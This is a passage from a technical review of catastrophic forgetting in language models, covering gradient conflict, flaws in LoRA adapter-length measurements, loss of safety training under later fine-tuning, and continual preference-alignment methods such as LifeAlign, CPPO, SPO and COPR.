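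A test also needs a case where the tasks are certain to conflict. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) provides one by gradually changing the second task until it requires opposite outputs for the same inputs. As the second task changed, the gradients became more opposed and forgetting increased. Forgetting was greatest when the tasks were exact opposites and the gradients pointed in opposite directions. Results varied more for intermediate tasks, partly because one of the gradients could be very small.

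Gradient conflict may not predict performance even when it is measured well. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) found that conflicting gradients did not correlate well with how networks performed after learning several tasks together. *ForkMerge* (2023) also found only a weak relation between conflict and harm from an additional task. In both cases, the networks were trained on the tasks jointly, so continued training on a task could correct damage to it as it occurred, which is not possible in sequential training.

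### Conflict measured example by example

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, tested gradient opposition separately for each old answer. They gave questions from four benchmarks to five Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They then trained each model on the questions it got wrong and recorded which of its previously correct answers it lost.

For each right answer, they calculated the inner product of its loss gradient with that of the new training questions. They ranked the answers with negative products and compared the most negative third with the least negative third. On MMLU, Qwen2.5 7B lost 36.0% of the answers in the most negative third and 0.9% in the least negative third. Models lost more answers from the most negative third in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, although the difference was small for Llama 3.2 3B on medical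 questions (12.6% against 11.1%).

Yang and colleagues' result is the strongest evidence that opposing gradients predict forgetting in language models, but it has an important confound. When a model is less sure of an answer, the loss gradient tends to be larger, which makes a strongly negative gradient product more likely. The answer also tends to have a small margin, which makes it easier to lose even without opposing gradients. Yang and colleagues did not compare answers with equal starting margins. Jin and Ren found almost no correlation between gradient products and forgetting in their OLMo models, though they measured increases in loss on pretraining text rather than lost answers.

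Removing the opposing part of each update gives more direct evidence. On MMLU, Qwen2.5 1.5B learned 168 new answers but lost 188 old ones under ordinary fine-tuning. With orthogonal gradient descent, it learned 128 and lost 6. Yang and colleagues' method freezes every weight on which the old and new gradients disagree in sign. With this method, the model learned 168 answers and lost none, but the method had access to all the old questions, and its updates also reinforce the old answers.

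These experiments used supervised training on facts, and no comparable per-pair results exist for sequential DPO.

### What the length of the adapter contains

The adapter results have a different problem. Bhandari and colleagues used the PEFT library, which by default fills one matrix of each LoRA pair, A, with random numbers and the other, B, with zeros, according to Hugging Face's *LoRA* page. The product BA therefore starts at zero, but the adapter vector does not, because it lists the numbers in A and B separately.

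The starting length follows from the size of the random numbers. In PyTorch's LoRA code, the standard setting draws each number in A uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs. The average squared value is 1/(3n). At rank 32, A contains 32n numbers, so its expected squared length is 32/3 whatever the value of n. Bhandari and colleagues adapted seven matrices in each of 32 layers, or 224 in total, which gives

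$$\sqrt{224\times\frac{32}{3}}\approx 48.9$$

They report lengths of 48.8 to 49.4 after the first stage. They do not give the starting length or make this calculation, which assumes they kept the default initialisation. Still, the close match suggests that nearly all of the reported length was there before training.

Suppose each matrix contains a single number, with A starting at 10 and B at 0. The first stage raises B to 1, and the second returns it to 0, which erases everything the first stage learned. The adapter goes from (10, 1) to (10, 0), so it moves by only about 10% of its length. The cosine between the first-stage adapter and this movement is −0.10, an angle of about 96°. By the measures in the table, a complete reversal would therefore look like a small, nearly perpendicular step.

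The percentages therefore do not compare the second stage with what the first stage learned. On UltraFeedback, the adapter's length was 49.44 after instruction-following training. If the learned part was at right angles to the random start, its length was about √(49.44² − 48.88²), or 7.4. The second stage moved the adapter by 8.0, so by this estimate it moved the adapter about as far as the first stage had, rather than 16% as far. Most of the other runs don't allow this estimate because several of the reported lengths are at or slightly below 48.9, perhaps due to rounding in the 16-bit numbers used for training.

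The adapter cosines are diluted in the same way. If both stages on HH-RLHF moved the adapter equally far, a complete reversal would give a cosine of about −0.09. The measured cosine is −0.007, so the second stage did not simply undo the first. But that value could correspond to a cosine of about −0.08 with the part learned in the first stage.

Other work also suggests that A reveals little about what a model has learned. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) found that the A matrices from different tasks were similar mainly when training started from the same random numbers. *SEQR* (2025) cites a 2024 analysis by Zhu and colleagues in which B dominated learning and a frozen random A worked about as well as a trained one.

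Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that the raw vector is flawed, since doubling B and halving A changes it without changing the model. They used it because building the full products for a model of this size can take a great deal of memory. But the comparison does not require the full products. For adapters B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, the inner product is

$$\langle B_1A_1,\,B_2A_2\rangle=\operatorname{tr}\!\big[(B_1^{\top}B_2)(A_2A_1^{\top})\big]$$

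where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Both matrices in parentheses are only 32 by 32. The same formula gives the length of each product, so researchers could calculate how far the second stage moved the effective weights, and whether it reversed the first, from the saved adapters alone.

### Experiments that would separate conflict from drift

Existing results on HH-RLHF favour the explanation that the gradients conflict. The base model's helpfulness accuracy was 38.1% after training on harmlessness alone, and its harmlessness accuracy was 41.1% after training on helpfulness alone. Random changes with no preferred direction should improve about as many pairs as they harm and leave accuracy near 50%. But a random change could shift many pairs together in a single run, so repeating both runs with other seeds would strengthen this evidence.

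The gradient test needs larger batches and a baseline. For the baseline, researchers could measure the cosine between gradients from independent batches of the old objective, and do the same for the new one. Dividing the cosine between objectives by the square root of the product of these two values approximately removes the effect of noise. In the earlier example, with noise scales of 1,000 and batches of 32, each within-objective cosine would be about 0.031. Dividing the between-objective cosine of −0.0062 by 0.031 gives the true value of −0.2.

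To find which pairs conflict, researchers could move the weights slightly along the average second-stage update and rescore every old pair. The change in each pair's margin estimates the inner product of that margin's gradient with the update, without the need to store each gradient. If conflict explains the losses, these estimates should predict which pairs decline during the full second stage, even among pairs that started with similar margins. Repeating the measurement later in training would reveal conflict that develops only after the weights have moved.

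Changing the second stage would test the cause more directly:

| Change to the second stage | Expected result under conflict | Expected result under random drift |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the chosen and rejected responses | The old margin rises | The old margin falls about as much as before |
| Replace training with a random update of equal size | Much less average loss than from training | A similar average loss |
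| Halve the learning rate and double the number of steps | About the same loss | A smaller loss |
| Replay a few old pairs | The old preference recovers at some cost to the new one | The old preference recovers at little cost |

The random update should be the same size as the real one in each layer, measured on the product BA, because equal changes to the raw matrices could affect the model very differently. The learning-rate test uses the scaling rules that Luo and colleagues found in their grammar experiments. If the learning rate is halved and the number of steps is doubled, steady movement in one direction covers the same distance as before, while random movement covers only about 71% of its previous distance.

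Replay is the weakest of these tests if researchers measure only the old preference, because old examples can repair either kind of damage. The test is more informative if they also measure how well the model learns the new preference. If a few helpfulness pairs restored helpfulness and the model still learned harmlessness as well as it did without replay, the two objectives could not be fundamentally opposed, even if ordinary sequential training had reduced helpfulness.

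## Safety training and longer sequences of objectives

If conflict between old and new data causes most forgetting, safety training should remove the unsafe behaviour a model has learned but do less damage to unrelated skills. *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2023) reports roughly this pattern in LLaMA 7B. The researchers trained the model first on safe examples, then on a mixture of useful tasks, safe text and unsafe text, and then on safe examples again.

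### Safety training after other tuning

Zhao and colleagues tested three kinds of unsafe text. The biased examples came from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, and gave a stereotyped answer where the correct one was "unknown". The toxic examples were documents that a classifier scored above 0.9 for toxicity, and the harmful ones were chatbot answers that human annotators labelled harmful. The useful tasks were reading comprehension and following instructions.

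The researchers had the model continue each training text and measured how much its words overlapped with the original. The forgetting rate is the fall in this overlap during the final stage. This rate was highest for the unsafe examples in all three cases and reached about 60% for toxic text after 1,000 steps.

The model's behaviour on new prompts changed in the same way. In the table, higher bias and toxicity scores are worse, and the reading score measures overlap with the correct answers.

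| Unsafe text in the mixture | Measure | Before the mixture | After the mixture | After safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | Bias | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Biased | Reading | 45.7 | 82.4 | 75.7 |
| Toxic | Toxicity | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Toxic | Reading | 45.7 | 76.6 | 68.1 |

Safety training reversed 98% of the rise in bias but only 18% of the gain in reading. For toxicity, the figures were 95% and 28%.

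Much of the difference comes from conflict between the new training examples and the toxic ones. When the final stage used unbiased answers instead of non-toxic text, the forgetting rate for toxic examples was only about 19%, close to the 20.6% for the useful tasks. Safety training therefore made the model forget toxic examples quickly only when the new examples dealt with toxicity.

But conflict can't be the whole explanation. In that test, the forgetting rate for non-toxic examples was only 7.3%. When the researchers trained on toxic text in the final stage instead, the model still forgot earlier toxic examples more than non-toxic ones, the opposite of what we would expect from conflict alone. Toxic text may be easier to forget, as some pretraining passages were in Jin and Ren's experiments.

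The gap in forgetting between unsafe and other examples grew with model size. GPT-2 Medium, with 334 million parameters, forgot all kinds of examples at similar rates. Larger models forgot safe examples and useful tasks about as much as GPT-2 Medium did, but forgot more of the unsafe examples. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because larger models are better at telling texts apart by meaning. The gap remained when they trained only the last layer of each model, so it doesn't depend on having more weights to train.

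They also used the forgetting rate to find unsafe examples. Their filter trains a model on the mixture, gives it a short round of safety training, and discards every example with a forgetting rate above 10%. When a quarter of the mixture was unsafe, the filter's F1 score was 82.3 for bias, 81.2 for toxicity and 68.7 for harmfulness, whereas discarding everything would have scored 40. A fresh copy of the model trained on the filtered data had a bias score of 0.08 and a reading score of 83.1. It therefore kept the reading skill that safety training had partly removed.

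Fast forgetting did not give lasting protection. Zhao and colleagues alternated between the biased mixture and safety training, and the model became biased again as soon as training on the mixture resumed. After many rounds, it was more biased than after the first. They conclude that safety training does not completely remove the unsafe knowledge. However, each round reused the same biased examples, so some of the relapse was new learning.

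### Safety training before other tuning

Developers often release a model after safety training, and their customers then tune it for particular tasks. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared this order with the reverse, using supervised fine-tuning on Llama 2 7B. The three safety tasks were recognising toxic statements about 13 groups (ToxiGen), answering questions that test for social bias (BBQ), and responding gracefully to criticism of an unsafe remark (SaFeRDialogues). The other tasks were answering school science questions, five-option commonsense questions, and yes-or-no commonsense questions.

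The table gives the fall in accuracy on whichever task came first, in percentage points.

| Other task | Safety task | Other task forgotten, when first | Safety task forgotten, when first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | ToxiGen | 0.1 | 6.9 |
| Science | BBQ | 1.0 | 43.5 |
| Science | SaFeRDialogues | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Commonsense, five options | ToxiGen | −0.1 | 4.0 |
| Commonsense, five options | BBQ | 16.9 | 46.9 |
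| Commonsense, five options | SaFeRDialogues | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Commonsense, yes or no | ToxiGen | 9.3 | 38.1 |
| Commonsense, yes or no | BBQ | 7.4 | 13.5 |
| Commonsense, yes or no | SaFeRDialogues | −1.0 | 4.4 |

The safety task lost more points in all nine pairs, but the comparison depends partly on how forgetting is measured. Before safety training, the model scored 61% on the yes-or-no commonsense questions, 11 points above guessing. Training on BBQ, the safety task, removed 7.4 of those 11 points, or about two-thirds. When the model learned BBQ first, it later lost about a fifth of its advantage over guessing on that task. By this measure, the model forgot more of the commonsense task than of the safety task.

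The large losses on BBQ may also reflect a tendency to always give a definite answer, more than a change in social attitudes. Half the BBQ training questions don't include enough information to answer them, so the correct response is that the answer can't be determined. Ung and colleagues observed that the model did much worse on these questions than on the answerable ones. Science and commonsense questions always have a definite answer, so training on them would make the model less likely to choose that response.

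They also asked whether the losses fell equally on different social groups. They define biased forgetting for a group g on task A as

$$\text{BiasedForgetting}_{A,g}=\text{Forgetting}_{A,g}-\text{Forgetting}_{A}$$

where the first term on the right is the fall in accuracy on examples about that group and the second is the fall on the whole task. If overall accuracy falls by 10 points and accuracy on statements about one group falls by 15, biased forgetting for that group is 5.

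On ToxiGen, statements about Muslims suffered the largest losses after all three later tasks. Statements about Jewish people and Native Americans were also among the five worst affected of the 13 groups. The largest biased forgetting was 10.1 points, after training on the yes-or-no questions. On BBQ, age and disability stayed among the four worst affected of nine categories, while religion and socioeconomic status stayed among the four least affected. The results on the two datasets therefore don't show that safety information about any one kind of group is always the most fragile.

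Ung and colleagues usually report the figure for the worst group, but some group will almost always do worse than average by chance. ToxiGen has roughly 340 test statements per group, so sampling error alone could put the worst of 13 groups about 5 points above the average. The stability of the rankings across training tasks is better evidence of real differences between groups. The ranking after science training had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the ranking after training on the five-option questions, and 0.46 with the ranking after the yes-or-no questions.

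To explain why safety tasks lost more, Ung and colleagues looked at the curvature of the loss. At the end of training on a task, its gradient is close to zero, so the first-order rule predicts almost no change from a small step. The next term in the approximation then matters most:

$$L_A(\theta_{AB})-L_A(\theta_A)\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}H\,\Delta\theta\;\le\;\tfrac12\,\rho(H)\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2$$

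Here θ_A and θ_AB are the weights after the first and second tasks, Δθ is the change between them, and L_A is the loss on the first task. H describes how the loss curves in every direction, and ρ(H) is its sharpest curvature. If later training moves the weights by 0.1, the loss can rise by up to 0.5 when ρ(H) is 100, but only by up to 0.05 when it is 10.

The loss curved much more sharply after training on BBQ or ToxiGen than after the other tasks. Curvature explained 85% of the variation in average forgetting, though the comparison covers only six tasks and the researchers estimated each curvature from 50 examples. SaFeRDialogues had low curvature and little forgetting, so safety tasks are not inherently easy to forget.

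A third stage of training on 5% of the original safety data (about 110 examples for ToxiGen or BBQ) brought safety scores nearly back to their earlier level, with only a small loss on the other task. This recovery would be stronger evidence that the model had retained its safety knowledge if the researchers had also used the same examples to train a model with no earlier safety training.

Both studies used supervised fine-tuning on models now several generations old, so their percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The studies still support the general claim that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour.

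### Six objectives in sequence

*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six preference datasets in this order: instruction-following, human-like answers, harmlessness, helpfulness, safety and truthfulness. Each stage consisted of three passes of SFT and three of DPO.

Li and colleagues measured the word overlap between the model's written answers and reference answers (BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L), and had another language model rate the answers. The ratings are more informative here because an equally good answer can use different words from the reference. The table also includes the average rating just after training on each task, calculated from the published final score and backward transfer.

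| Method | Rating just after each task | Final rating | Backward transfer | Final average of all three measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 47.4 | 39.7 | −9.2 | 22.3 |
| L2P | 31.3 | 34.0 | +3.3 | 18.8 |
| GEM | 53.9 | 45.2 | −10.5 | 25.9 |
| CPPO | 54.6 | 46.1 | −10.2 | 25.9 |
| EWC | 56.0 | 46.2 | −11.8 | 26.1 |
| O-LoRA | 63.9 | 48.7 | −18.3 | 23.5 |
| Replay | 54.7 | 49.1 | −6.7 | 32.2 |
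| LifeAlign | 56.3 | 57.4 | +1.3 | 37.7 |
| A separate model for each task | – | 54.8 | – | 36.9 |
| All six tasks together | – | 57.0 | – | 38.0 |

GEM, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, checks each training step against stored examples. EWC stands for elastic weight consolidation. L2P learns short prompts for different tasks, and O-LoRA keeps the adapters for different tasks orthogonal to one another.

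Backward transfer alone would give a misleading ranking. L2P has the best value because it learned so little. O-LoRA has the worst, but its final rating is still 9 points above that of plain sequential training because it learned much more. Only LifeAlign combined good initial learning with almost no average loss.

LifeAlign starts from ordinary replay. During each stage it mixes in stored examples from earlier tasks, and afterwards it adds a random 20% of the new data to the store. It then changes the DPO loss so that training concentrates on pairs the model still gets wrong:

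$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FPO}}=-(1-\sigma(r))^2\log\sigma(r)$$

where r is the reward margin. The factor in front of the logarithm shrinks as the margin grows. Differentiating the loss gives the strength of the push on each pair:

| Reward margin | Push under DPO | Push under LifeAlign's loss |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.0003 |

Li and colleagues say that the two losses are nearly identical for pairs with a margin of zero or below, but at zero the gradient of their loss is only 60% as large as DPO's. The loss can spare well-learned old pairs only if the reference model predates the training on them, because updating the reference resets every margin to zero.

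The second part of LifeAlign edits the weight changes after each stage. It first keeps only the strongest patterns in each LoRA update, enough to account for 90% of the update's squared size. It then halves the part of the update that lies along the same directions as updates from earlier tasks. For example, if an earlier update lay along (1, 0) and the new one is (0.6, 0.8), the method adds (0.3, 0.8) to the model. It treats all overlap as conflict, so it also halves changes that would have reinforced an earlier preference.

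Editing the weight updates helped more than changing the loss. Replay alone gave a final rating of 49.1. Changing the loss raised it to 51.8, editing the updates raised it to 55.6, and doing both raised it to 57.4.

LifeAlign's advantage over replay varied between models. Its final rating was 8.3 points higher on Qwen and 3.5 points higher on Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.7 points higher on Mistral 7B, where its backward transfer was −1.7. When Li and colleagues reversed the task order on Qwen, LifeAlign's backward transfer was +0.5, compared with −3.4 for replay.

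These results don't isolate forgetting caused by DPO, because each stage also included SFT at 20 times DPO's learning rate, which may have caused much of the loss. Backward transfer is an average over five earlier tasks, so it can hide a large loss on one of them.

### Weighting responses and limiting drift

*CPPO* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024), one of the methods in that comparison, adapts reinforcement learning to a sequence of preferences. It gives each response the model generates two weights. One controls how strongly the model learns from the response's reward, and the other controls how strongly training holds the response's probability near its value under the previous model.

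| Response | Learning from the reward | Staying near the old model |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, high reward | Stronger | Stronger |
| Likely, low reward | Stronger | Weaker |
| Unlikely, high reward | Stronger | Weaker |
| Unlikely, low reward | Weaker | Weaker |
| All others | Unchanged | Unchanged |

A uniform penalty would also preserve the old model's likely but bad responses. CPPO lets training change those responses and protects the likely ones that earn a high reward. The method assumes that old data is unavailable, so it protects earlier behaviour through responses to new prompts.

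Zhang and colleagues tested CPPO on summaries of Reddit posts, first about relationships and then about other subjects. They report that it matched human preferences more consistently than strong continual-learning methods. In the LifeAlign paper, Li and colleagues found that CPPO had worse backward transfer than replay. They had re-implemented CPPO for a different and longer set of tasks, so their result doesn't contradict the original one.

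In the Reddit experiment, forgetting also occurred in the reward model. After training on the second group of posts, its accuracy on the first group's preferences fell from 74.4% to 69.7%. With a penalty on changes to important weights, accuracy fell only to 72.0%. If the reward model forgets an earlier preference, the language model may learn from the wrong scores even if its own training is otherwise stable.

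Lou and colleagues apply weights to preference pairs instead. Their method, sequential preference optimisation (SPO), multiplies the push on each new pair by

$$\sigma(-\xi_2\phi_2+\xi_1\phi_1)$$

Here φ₁ is how much the first stage widened the gap between the pair's two responses, φ₂ is how much the second stage has widened it so far, and ξ₁ and ξ₂ are positive constants. Suppose both constants are 0.3 and the second stage has just begun, so φ₂ is zero. A pair gets a weight of 0.77 if the old preference agrees and φ₁ is 4, or 0.23 if the old preference disagrees and φ₁ is −4. Plain DPO would give both pairs a weight of 0.5.

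With this protection, SPO's 7-billion-parameter model beat plain sequential DPO on helpfulness, the first objective, but did worse on harmlessness, winning only 41.9% and 40.5% of comparisons on two sets of questions. The 13-billion-parameter model won 57.5% and 54.3% of comparisons on the same sets, so it kept more of the helpfulness preference without giving up harmlessness.

For longer sequences, Lou and colleagues subtract a term for every earlier stage. If all earlier preferences are equally important, the coefficient for the stage i steps back is proportional to α(1 − α)^{i−1}. With α at 0.5, the coefficients are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. Older preferences get smaller coefficients, but the method does not neglect them, because each later update already includes some protection for earlier preferences.

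*COPR* (2024) gives each stage a fixed target. It takes several ranked responses to a prompt, converts their ranks into rewards, and calculates how an ideal model would divide probability among them. If the previous model assigns equal probability to two responses, rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 with β at 1 give a target of 73% for the better response and 27% for the worse. DPO would keep widening the gap, including on replayed pairs, but COPR's loss pushes the model back toward the target if it goes past it.

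COPR also stores the targets for 5% of earlier prompts. During later stages, it penalises the model for moving further from those targets than it was when the stage began. The penalty for each earlier task grows while the model is beyond that starting distance and shrinks when the model is closer.

The test sequence for Llama 7B was question answering, summarising Reddit posts and writing positive film reviews. Models automatically scored performance on each task from 0 to 1.

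| Method | Final average | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential SFT | 0.720 | −0.043 |
| SFT with an equal penalty on all weight changes | 0.728 | −0.024 |
| SFT with EWC | 0.736 | −0.013 |
| DPO with replay | 0.758 | −0.024 |
| COPR | 0.774 | −0.029 |
| COPR with ordinary replay instead of limits | 0.755 | −0.031 |
| COPR without any protection for old tasks | 0.700 | −0.054 |

COPR had the highest final average of the methods that did not retrain on all the old data, but it forgot slightly more than DPO with replay. Its advantage therefore came from learning each task better. Replacing its limits with ordinary replay lowered the final average but barely changed backward transfer. Task order had a larger effect on backward transfer, which ranged from −0.006 to −0.049 across four orders.

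### Uniform and selective protection

An equal penalty on all weight changes treats all earlier learning alike. CPPO, SPO and LifeAlign's loss are instead based on the assumption that some responses or pairs need more protection than others. If forgetting is very uneven, selective methods should preserve more earlier learning for the same amount of new learning.

The closest comparison is between the two SFT penalties in COPR's experiments. EWC, which protects important weights more strongly, led to about half as much forgetting as the penalty that protects all weights equally, and to a slightly higher final average. The difference in forgetting was roughly twice the variation between runs, so it is suggestive but not conclusive. EWC could also do better even if performance fell equally on every old example, because some weights may matter more for all of them.

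The LifeAlign results give only modest support for treating examples differently. LifeAlign's selective loss reduced forgetting, but its edit to the weight updates helped more and does not distinguish between old examples. SPO's results show that weighting pairs can preserve an earlier preference, but Lou and colleagues did not compare the weighting with an equally strong uniform penalty.

These experiments therefore support some form of selective protection, but they do not establish that forgetting itself is uneven. A better test would give every method the same amount of replay and vary only how each method divides it among old preference pairs. Jin and Ren's replay experiments came close to this for supervised fine-tuning, and targeted replay usually did better than random replay.
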